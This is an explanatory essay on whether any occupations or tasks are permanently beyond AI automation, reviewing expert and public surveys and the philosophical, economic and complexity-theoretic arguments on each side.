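# Are some occupations or tasks permanently beyond AI automation for technical reasons?

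## What the surveys asked, and who answered "never"

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Looms took over weaving, automatic exchanges took over connecting telephone calls, and artificial intelligence (AI) now writes, translates and programs. Some AI researchers, philosophers and economists hold that certain work will always need a person, however good the machines become. Others think all work will eventually be automated.

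People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. One is whether a machine can do a job at all. Another is whether it can do the job for no more than a person would charge. For example, a robot that needs ten minutes and a technician to fold a shirt can do the task, but it is too expensive for any shop to buy. A third is whether customers would still want a human being even if a machine did the job well and cheaply. A *permanent technical limit* is a task that no machine could ever do as well and as cheaply as a person. The term excludes work that is merely hard for today's machines and work that people would rather give to other people.

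Much of the evidence on what AI researchers believe about this comes from three surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on the same two conferences and received 738 responses. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and received 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reported the peer-reviewed results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys together.

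AI Impacts asked about dozens of single tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and also asked about the end point of automation in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. It is enough that someone could build the machines. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any part of the work where being human is itself the advantage, as it is for a juror.

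This wording excludes customers' preference for a human, but it doesn't separate technical impossibility from cost. By the definition, a respondent who thinks a robot plumber is possible but will always cost more than a human one should say FAOL will never come, and so should a respondent who thinks a robot plumber is impossible. Readers can't tell from the answers which of the two a respondent believes.

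### How a "never" could get into the data

Neither question had a "never" option. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two framings (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event having happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance of the event happening within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, because of a mistake in 2016 that later surveys kept for consistency).

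A sceptic in the fixed-probabilities group could type "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. Grace and colleagues kept these answers, replacing them with 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data and with the largest number anyone else had given in the 2022 data. They found that the exact ceiling made no difference to their results. This makes sense because they average probabilities year by year, and any answer of that order adds essentially zero to the average for 2100. A sceptic in the fixed-years group could not answer "never". They could at most write 0% for the next 50 years, which someone who expected full automation in 2090 could also write.

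Grace and colleagues do not say how many people typed "never", and AI Impacts' pages on the three surveys give no count either, whether by milestone, by occupation or for 2016. But a rough figure for 2023 follows from some averages that Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, printed in the course of a reanalysis. For FAOL, the median respondent gave 40, 70 and 100 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% questions. The mean answers were about 508,000, 784,000 and 1,010,000 years. Only a few gigantic entries can pull a mean that far from its median. If each of those entries is a "never" coded as 100,000,000, then the share of respondents who typed it is the mean divided by 100,000,000:

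- for a 10% chance, 508,000 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.5%
- for a 50% chance, 784,000 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.8%
- for a 90% chance, 1,010,000 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1.0%

Of the 774 people who answered the FAOL question, about 390 saw this framing, so the shares represent two, three and four people.

The same calculation works for the HLMI answers, which came from 875 people. The mean answers were 41 years for a 10% chance, 1,310 years for a 50% chance and 457,000 years for a 90% chance. A single "never", entered as 100,000,000, would have raised the mean by more than 114,000 years, so apparently nobody answered "never" for a 10% or a 50% chance, and about four people did for a 90% chance.

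These counts are inferred by assuming that Adamczewski's averages include the coded answers, though it is hard to see what else could have produced such numbers. Some respondents may also have typed huge finite figures, such as ten million years, which would make the true count lower still. A tally of the public, anonymised dataset would settle the matter.

The meaning of a "never" also depends on which question it answered. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a permanent barrier, and otherwise expects automation this century, should answer "never" to the 90% question and give ordinary dates for the other two, so a "never" at 90% can reflect fairly mild doubt. Only a "never" to the 10% question shows confidence that automation will not happen. By this measure, about two people in 390 were that confident about occupations, and nobody was about tasks.

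The true share of sceptics could also be higher because people who find a question silly tend to leave it blank. In 2023, Grace and colleagues dropped 568 incomplete answers to the timing questions, about 3% of the total, and another 95 that had no usable number of years. The survey's most skipped question asked how many years it would take until machines could replace AI researchers, and about one in ten of those who saw it gave no answer. Since only around 1% answered "never", relatively few sceptics among the people who gave no answer could double or triple that figure.

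The fixed-years answers look far more sceptical. At least 15% of that group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and the median answer was 10%, compared with a median of 50% for HLMI within 40 years. Most of these zeros probably don't mean "never". Respondents were randomly assigned to a framing, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions, and in the fixed-probabilities group at least 15% put even a 10% chance of FAOL a century or more away. People with those views would naturally answer 0%, or close to it, for the next 50 years. The zeros show that a sizeable minority thought full automation was very remote, but the fixed-years framing could not record how many of them thought it impossible.

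### The gap between tasks and occupations

In every survey, respondents placed full automation of labor (FAOL) more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though the two are nearly the same event by definition. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every job. To get the dates below, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

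| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Responses on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table. The 2017 paper has 122 years from 2016, which makes 2138.)

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. It may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The lead-in to the two questions also differed. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, the FAOL group had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons,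 retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an existing occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimate a date for that too.

The lead-in seems the most likely reason the FAOL dates come out later. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent saw an even chance of automating their chosen late occupation in 100 years, and an even chance of automating all occupations in 90. Respondents had just pictured the hardest job they could think of, and they gave almost the same number for all occupations. Someone who reads only the words "every task" may never picture a hard case. Even if this is right, it doesn't show which group had the better forecast, because thinking about hard cases could correct careless optimism or could just as easily fix people's minds on one daunting example.

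The fixed-years framing also pushes answers later. For HLMI in 2023, respondents asked for probabilities reached 50% at 34 years, compared with 17 years for those asked for dates. Effects this large are a reason to distrust any single year from these surveys, and Grace and colleagues themselves count them as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools them with equal weight, using the median respondent instead of the average. That gives a 20% chance by 2048 that machines could do all tasks or occupations, and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents varied widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in the choice of the median. Still, there is a practical reason to report a single figure, because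 readers of articles that quote the survey mostly see only the earlier date, HLMI's. Of seven articles that quoted either date from the 2023 survey, six quoted HLMI alone and one quoted both.

The unpooled FAOL answers are more interesting for the question of permanent limits. Adamczewski plotted the probability that each respondent's curve gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and the answers fell into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty, with few in between. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. By 2500 a majority of the FAOL group was close to certain, but a substantial minority still was not, and under the original method of averaging, Adamczewski's version of the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Any respondents who think the answer is "never" would be in that minority. These results call for some caution because the fixed-years group gave no answers for dates after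 2073. Their probabilities for 2100 come from the curve that Adamczewski or the original authors fitted to their three answers.

Respondents in 2023 also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into the categories of O*NET, a US database of occupations. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). No manual trade made the top five. The respondents may have judged research to be the hardest thing people do, but they were themselves computing researchers, who know the difficulties of their own work better than those of electrical work, and they had answered a question about AI researchers shortly before.

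### Surveys that did offer "never"

A few other polls offered "never" as an answer. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They could choose dates from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" or "never". This standard is much easier to meet than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, since it covers most professions rather than all tasks and sets no condition on cost. Walsh took the definition from a 2012–2013 survey of 170 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median date for a 50% chance was 2040.

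Walsh's experts were more cautious. Their median years for an even chance were 2061 (AI experts) and 2065 (robotics experts), and for a 90% chance they were 2109 and 2118. Walsh does not report the share who chose "never". Because the 90% medians fall after 2100, over half of each group must have answered either "after 2100" or "never" to that question, but the number who chose "never" could be very small or very large.

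The highest share of "never" answers comes from a poll that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran in 2016 among Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a senior group in the field. Walsh recounts that 80 of 193 Fellows replied and 25% of them said "never", compared with around 1% in the AI Impacts data. Several differences between the surveys may explain the gap. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A person can doubt that while expecting machines to do every job competently. Etzioni also asked when "we will achieve" it, so people who think it possible but expect nobody to manage it could answer "never". The Fellows chose from four answers (within 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, or never), and a listed "never" is easier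 to choose than one that has to be typed into a box meant for a number. It is unclear how much each difference contributed.

A similar share said "never" in interviews. In February and March 2022, an interviewer asked 97 machine-learning researchers whether AI would ever become general enough to have, perhaps, the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs. Three quarters said at some point that it would, including nine who also said it would not, and 22% said only that it would not. Among those who said it would never happen, the most common reason was that they could not see it coming from current progress in AI. That is a long-term forecast based on the methods of early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, more than a claim about a permanent limit, and it gives no reason to think that other methods must fail too.

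Only a minority of AI researchers say "never", from about 1% to about 25% depending on what the survey asks about and how easy it makes that answer to give. These polls are all old by the standards of the field; AI Impacts closed its latest one in October 2023. At least one panel has since come to expect larger effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months up to the spring of 2026. This says little directly about "never", because someone can expect a larger impact and still think that some task will never be automated.

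### What the public thinks

Outside the field, "never" is the majority view. The American Staffing Association (ASA), a trade group for firms that supply workers to employers, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 2,037 US adults in June 2023. In ASA's *AI Outlook* (2023), 85% agreed that automation will never be able to take over some tasks from humans, and 47% agreed strongly. ASA has an obvious interest in continued demand for human workers. Agreement rose with age, from 75% of Generation Z to 90% of baby boomers, and varied little by line of work, with 81% agreeing in industrial jobs and 87% in engineering, IT and science.

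This 85% is not directly comparable with the researchers' 1%, because the two groups answered different questions. A single task anywhere in the economy is enough to make the ASA statement true. The pollsters also did not tell people to exclude work where being human is the point, so anyone who thought of a priest, a juror or a parent could agree without holding any view about technology. People who agreed did not necessarily feel safe, since 47% of employed respondents told the same pollsters that automation could easily replace their own jobs, up from 27% in 2017.

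## Why some hold that certain work can never be automated

A few philosophers, social scientists and mathematicians have argued that certain work can never be automated. Most of their arguments, even if sound, would rule out only one kind of machine or one way of building it.

### Skill without rules

In the 1960s and 1970s, the leading AI researchers hoped to produce intelligence by writing down facts and rules for a computer to apply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they would fail, and explained why in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, restated the case in a long new introduction. In outline:

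1. To act sensibly, a person has to see which few of the countless facts about a situation matter.
2. People see this through practical skill, which depends on having a body, needs and long experience.
3. Practical skill is not a set of rules that people apply without noticing, so nobody can write it out for a computer.
4. A computer that works only from written facts and rules will therefore lack common sense.

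The third premise needs the most support. The brothers based it on how people learn, which they divided into five stages. A chess novice applies rules about features that anyone can spot, such as which side has more pieces. With some experience, the player also notices features that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player sets goals and looks for what affects them, and a proficient one sees where the game is heading. For a grandmaster, the right move simply comes to mind. Dreyfus sees no more reason to think the grandmaster still follows the novice's rules unconsciously than to think a cyclist who learned with training wheels now rides on invisible ones.

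Critics answered that this only describes how expertise feels. The brain could be applying rules below awareness, and for years nobody had a convincing alternative, until neural networks provided one. A neural network is a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs match its training examples, without being given rules for the task. Dreyfus cites NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers who trained it from different starting points found no consistent set of features that it had picked out.

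That result fitted Dreyfus's account of skill, but it also removed the obstacle to machines, since perhaps computers could be skilled without rules too. Dreyfus accepted this and asked instead whether networks could learn what people know. One reason for doubt was that a network may generalise from its examples in a way no person would. Dreyfus tells the story, possibly apocryphal, of an army network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows.

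Dreyfus also doubted that a machine could determine which facts are relevant. He imagined a baseball manager who sends in a batter with a poor average because he does well in day games. The team's owner objects that the batter does badly against left-handed pitchers. Any fact may matter only in some situations, or only in combination with other facts, so the number of statistics a machine would have to gather grows exponentially.

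Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts to the results. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But most of what people do, unlike backgammon, doesn't end with a winner. Dreyfus thought that people sense directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, whether they are acting appropriately, and that a machine would have to share "enough human concerns and human structure" to learn as they do.

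These objections amount to a prediction that a machine without anything like a human body and human needs won't learn to generalise as people do, not a claim of permanent impossibility. Dreyfus wrote that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible, and that engineers could in principle copy the brain's mechanisms to get intelligence in restricted domains.

That prediction has done badly for language. Dreyfus suggests that to know what "it" means in "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", a reader has to imagine how Mary feels. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, now routinely handle such sentences without a body. The tank story is still relevant, because networks still sometimes learn the wrong lesson from their examples. This makes them unreliable in ways that are hard to foresee, but engineers can reduce the problem with better data and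 testing.

Some critics think Dreyfus conceded too much. Sharkey, in *Dreyfus on AI*, criticizes his "excessive receptivity" to neural-network research, which Sharkey thinks reduces intelligence to electrical events. This dispute is about what intelligence is, and a machine might do a job well whichever side is right.

### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor applied a similar idea to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "We can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people can't fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Programmers have to understand every step of a task before they can automate it, but people can't state the steps of many things they do, such as developing a hypothesis or organising a closet. Those tasks are therefore hard to program, while bookkeeping,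 which follows exact procedures, is not. Autor used this to explain why employment in the United States had grown in high-paid and low-paid work but not in between.

The paradox limits only machines that people program step by step. Autor discussed two ways round it, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises as environmental control and machine learning. Environmental control means changing the surroundings so that the task no longer requires judgement. According to a commentary from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, one of Autor's examples was Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots. They carry shelves of goods across a clear floor to human workers, who pick out the items. The robots need no common sense because Amazon has arranged the floor to suit them.

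In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples of people doing a task, and it infers the rules that those people follow but can't state. This doesn't require changing the surroundings in which the task is done. In 2014 Autor was sceptical about how far either machine learning or changing the surroundings would go, and called the challenges of replacing workers in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity "immense".

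Autor has since become less sure. The subtitle of *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) runs from "unbridled enthusiasm" through "qualified optimism" to "vast uncertainty", the last of which refers to the era of AI. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* describes the question as whether economists' earlier models can capture what machine learning does to jobs. They may not, because Autor's earlier model separated tasks whose rules a programmer could write from tasks whose rules nobody could state, and a machine that learns from examples can do some of both.

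People still can't say all that they know, so the paradox stands, but it matters much less for automation. A machine still needs either examples or some measure of success to learn from, and a lot of skilled work leaves no record. For example, no manual describes how a seized pipe joint feels just before it gives. Engineers could collect such data with sensors or let robots practise, but both take time and money. Some trades will therefore probably be slow and expensive to automate, but this difficulty is not a permanent limit.

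### Knowledge that belongs to a society

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that people who talk about tacit knowledge are mixing up different things, only one of which resists machines in principle. Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three kinds, which the summary on Chicago Reference describes roughly like this:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if someone made the effort.
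- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we can't describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge is the property of a society, such as the rules of its language.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls relational tacit knowledge the key to distinguishing the three kinds. Cycling shows how the other two differ. Balancing is hard to describe, but it depends on mechanics, and a machine with sensors and a motor can do it. To ride in traffic, a cyclist also has to know what a driver's wave means and which rules the locals ignore. These conventions vary from town to town and change over time.

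Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society itself, whose members' brains connect with one another much as neurons do within a single brain. Individuals draw on it as parasites by living among other people, so a machine that doesn't live in a society can't have it. Collins disagrees with Dreyfus here, as the title of an earlier review, Collins (1996), *Embedded or embodied*, suggests. Collins thinks a machine mainly lacks a place in society, which a body would not provide. The review accepts Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but finds three basic faults in his book.

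Language models are an obvious test, because language is a standard example of collective knowledge. They have learned to follow its rules, including many that no grammar book contains, by processing what a society had written rather than by growing up in one. A defender of Collins could object that the models depend on the knowledge of real speakers, but on Collins's account every individual person does too. Driverless taxis, which now carry passengers through city traffic, are also hard to reconcile with the bicycle example.

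The argument still holds for machines cut off from people, which will fall behind because conventions keep changing and many are never written down. But a system that deals with thousands of people a day, and learns from how they react, has some of the access that Collins says an individual needs. Sociologists can reasonably ask whether that counts as living in a society, but an employer would only need to know whether the machine kept up with the conventions. The argument applies to all machines only if none could ever take part in social life.

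### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much bolder claim, which they first set out in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it against later objections. They argue:

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social environment.
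3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of everything a complex system does.
4. No machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence as broad as a human being's.

This covers every computer, for all time. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics. Their third premise rests on the idea that complex systems are *non-ergodic*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two can differ. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability:

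- Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.
- Followed over time, a typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

Machine learning's performance guarantees hold only if the cases a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

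Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical replies. One is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They answer that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, which doesn't exist in a changing world. The other is the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They call this a conjecture and add that, even if it is true, someone would have to specify the starting state of about 10^26 particles and of everything around them.

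Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will ever model the whole human system. But this matters only if a machine needs such a model to do what people do, and that assumption is disputable. They support it by pointing out that disease or drugs in one part of the brain can disrupt thinking. Although this shows that a brain needs its parts, it doesn't show that only a brain can do a given task. A calculator, for example, does sums without modelling a person. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that partial models of complex systems exist, including language models that get syntax mostly right. A partial model is enough to automate a job if it does the work as well as a person, who also makes mistakes.

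It is also doubtful that a process must be unlearnable because it is non-ergodic. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but a program could learn its odds from past rounds and correctly predict that nearly every player will go broke. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. Yet they count all of inanimate nature as complex, which includes the weather, and computers forecast the weather usefully. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a program will fail. People have no guarantee about the future either, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic events without preparation. Brains presumably do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so it is unclear why a computer would need one.

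Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the article on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular programming benchmark after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of those problems, and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Seeing answers in training can raise scores, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training material. AI systems have now produced a number of such sequences, in the form of correct proofs of previously unsolved mathematical problems.

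The mathematician Roger Penrose reached a similar conclusion from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose holds that human insight is not limited in this way. Critics usually reply that nobody has shown that people can recognise the truth in every such case. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be a kind of computation that ordinary computers do not perform. If so, the limit applies to ordinary computers, and a machine built on the same physics as the brain might escape it.

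### Whether human behaviour can be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive and computer scientists accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle do it. But they offer what they present as a formal proof that nobody could build such a machine by learning from data, because the computation would take an astronomical amount of time.

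They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs of situations and the behaviours people show in them. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in s. For example, if 5 of 100 behaviours would be human-like, chance is 5%, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink, but not too fast, as the complexity of the situations, n, increases. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

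The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can always do so, given standard assumptions in computer science. The rest of the proof goes like this:

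1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if they were human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that, however impressive it looks, is wrong in exponentially many situations.

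The second step is disputed. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process, while human behaviour is highly structured, as when chess players follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary data, so the proof shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew. Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, would prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines learned to do years ago.

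Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, as Guerzhoy says. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure is hard to learn, even for a system whose design suits that structure.

The theorem's low bar also makes its conclusion hard to reconcile with experience. A random string of letters is almost never something a person would say, so a chatbot that replies sensibly even one time in ten is far above chance, and current ones do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and that rigorous tests will expose the failures. But then the theorem alone doesn't show whether the situations in any actual job are complex enough for the difficulty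 to matter.

In the later paper, Guerzhoy disputes the broader claim that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Evolution produced people who speak. If that was an intractable problem, either evolution solved it by an exponentially unlikely accident or the standard assumptions about which problems are hard are wrong. This argument is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not copy samples of human behaviour. It does suggest that a capable machine can be built without learning from human data. The backgammon program that Dreyfus described, for example, learned from its own games. Most employers also don't need human-like behaviour. A dishwasher cleans plates by a method no person would use, and machines could do many other jobs well and cheaply without resembling the people who used to do them.

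## Why others expect full automation in time, and what would change if some tasks held out

People who expect full automation often start from the fact that physical objects already do all the work in question, because people are physical objects. The argument runs:

1. People are physical systems, and between them they do every job there is.
2. So a physical system can do every job.
3. No known law of nature prevents anyone from building another system with the same abilities.
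4. So a machine could, in principle, do every job.

Someone who thinks the mind depends on an immaterial soul will reject the first step. Landgrebe and Smith accept it, and van Rooij and colleagues accept even the conclusion. But they deny that anyone could find out how to build such a machine. The argument doesn't address that objection, because an engineer can know that brains exist without knowing how to make one.

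The founders of AI research relied on a stronger claim. In the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, they conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (Bender, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Bender objects that they simply assumed learning and intelligence are computable. The argument from existence needs no such description and doesn't require the machine to be a digital computer. But it is also less informative, because it would still be sound if the only workable "machine" were brain tissue grown in a vat, and then the sceptics would be right about every computer.

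The argument also leaves out cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, enough to imitate between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Copying the brain operation by operation would therefore be far too expensive for most jobs today, although an engineer who found a simpler method wouldn't need to do so. The argument also doesn't establish when automation would happen. For thousands of years people could see from birds that heavy objects can fly, but they couldn't have worked out from birds when someone would build an aeroplane.

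### Whether machines need judgment

Richard Susskind, who writes on technology and the law, and his son Daniel, an economist, make a more practical case in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They divide professional work into tasks. A lawyer, for example, searches old cases, fills in standard documents, estimates the chances of winning and calms worried clients. Many of these tasks are routine, and a machine can do them without anything like professional judgment.

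For the remaining tasks, sceptics ask whether a machine could exercise judgment as a person does, while the Susskinds ask what problem judgment solves. Their answer is uncertainty. Clients want a lawyer's judgment because nobody knows how the court will rule. A program that has compared the case with thousands of earlier ones might predict the ruling better than the lawyer, without understanding justice. The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that a machine can match human experts only by copying how they think.

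They are right that this is a fallacy, and their point weakens several of the arguments from tacit knowledge. But removing a reason for saying "never" doesn't show that every task has a second method, or that the second method is cheap. Judgment also involves weighing what matters, as well as reducing uncertainty. A client offered a settlement may have to choose between money and a public apology, and even a perfect forecast of the trial wouldn't settle which matters more. Dividing a job into tasks can also hide part of it. While drafting a routine will, a good solicitor may notice that a relative is pressuring the client, which a list of tasks is unlikely to include.

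Another objection is moral. If a machine wrongly sentences someone or switches off a patient's life support, it can't meaningfully be blamed or punished, so perhaps a person should always decide. The Susskinds treat this as a question about what machines should be allowed to do. They accept that society may want to reserve some decisions for people, and they call for a public debate about which. Most professional work raises no such problem, and someone can be responsible for a result without having produced it. Hospitals, for instance, already answer for the results of their automated blood tests. But if the person who signs off can't tell whether the machine is right, that person is accountable only in name.

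### From automated research to robots

Many writers on AI safety and forecasting expect machines to take over nearly all work eventually. Some argue for this and some take it for granted.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, makes a narrower argument about AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky calls this PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). Developers might build it by training separate systems to write papers, design experiments and critique blueprints, then training others to judge the results and manage the rest. Today, the number of human researchers limits the pace of innovation. PASTA systems could copy themselves, and some of their ideas would be ways to make more and better PASTA systems, so research could speed up enormously. Karnofsky says this doesn't require artificial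 general intelligence, and concedes in a footnote that the date for transformative AI could be "Never".

Nothing in this requires a robot that can fix a sink. To get from automated research to automated plumbing takes a further step, namely that robotics is itself a research problem, so enough automated researchers would solve it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put that step into an equation:

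rate of improvement at physical tasks = (machine intelligence)^γ × F(K, L)

K is capital, such as laboratories and equipment, and L is labour. If γ is above zero, an explosion in machine intelligence also produces one in physical productivity. Aghion and colleagues warn that this equation may be wrong, and add in a footnote that physical productivity might instead have a fixed ceiling. The value of γ depends on how far thinking can replace trying things out. It is high for a robotics team that mostly needs better designs, and low for one that mostly needs to wait while thousands of grippers wear out in real kitchens.

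In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict full automation. They founded Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI and whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. They spend much of the essay arguing that people can't choose which technologies to develop. Inventors tend to make a discovery as soon as its prerequisites exist, often independently, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On this view, if machines that replace workers are possible and hugely profitable, someone will build them.

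Barnett and colleagues state in half a sentence that a machine can in principle perform any task, and they don't defend the claim. They support their claim about cost with an example: a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This shows why robots would be useful, but whether they would be cheaper depends on what they cost to build, run and repair, which the essay doesn't discuss. The essay also says that societies can easily restrict a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. In any job where a robot is only slightly cheaper than a person, the person is such a substitute, so by the essay's own reasoning a ban on robots in that job could last. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the essay's determinism altogether and thinks people can choose to develop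 some technologies before others.

People can also expect full automation but think it will come late. The commentator Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, criticises the company's founders for believing that AI with human-level breadth is still relatively far off. Other writers simply assume full automation. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post for animal-welfare campaigners, says that artificial general intelligence "replaces human labor and judgment across every domain", and treats this as part of what "general" means.

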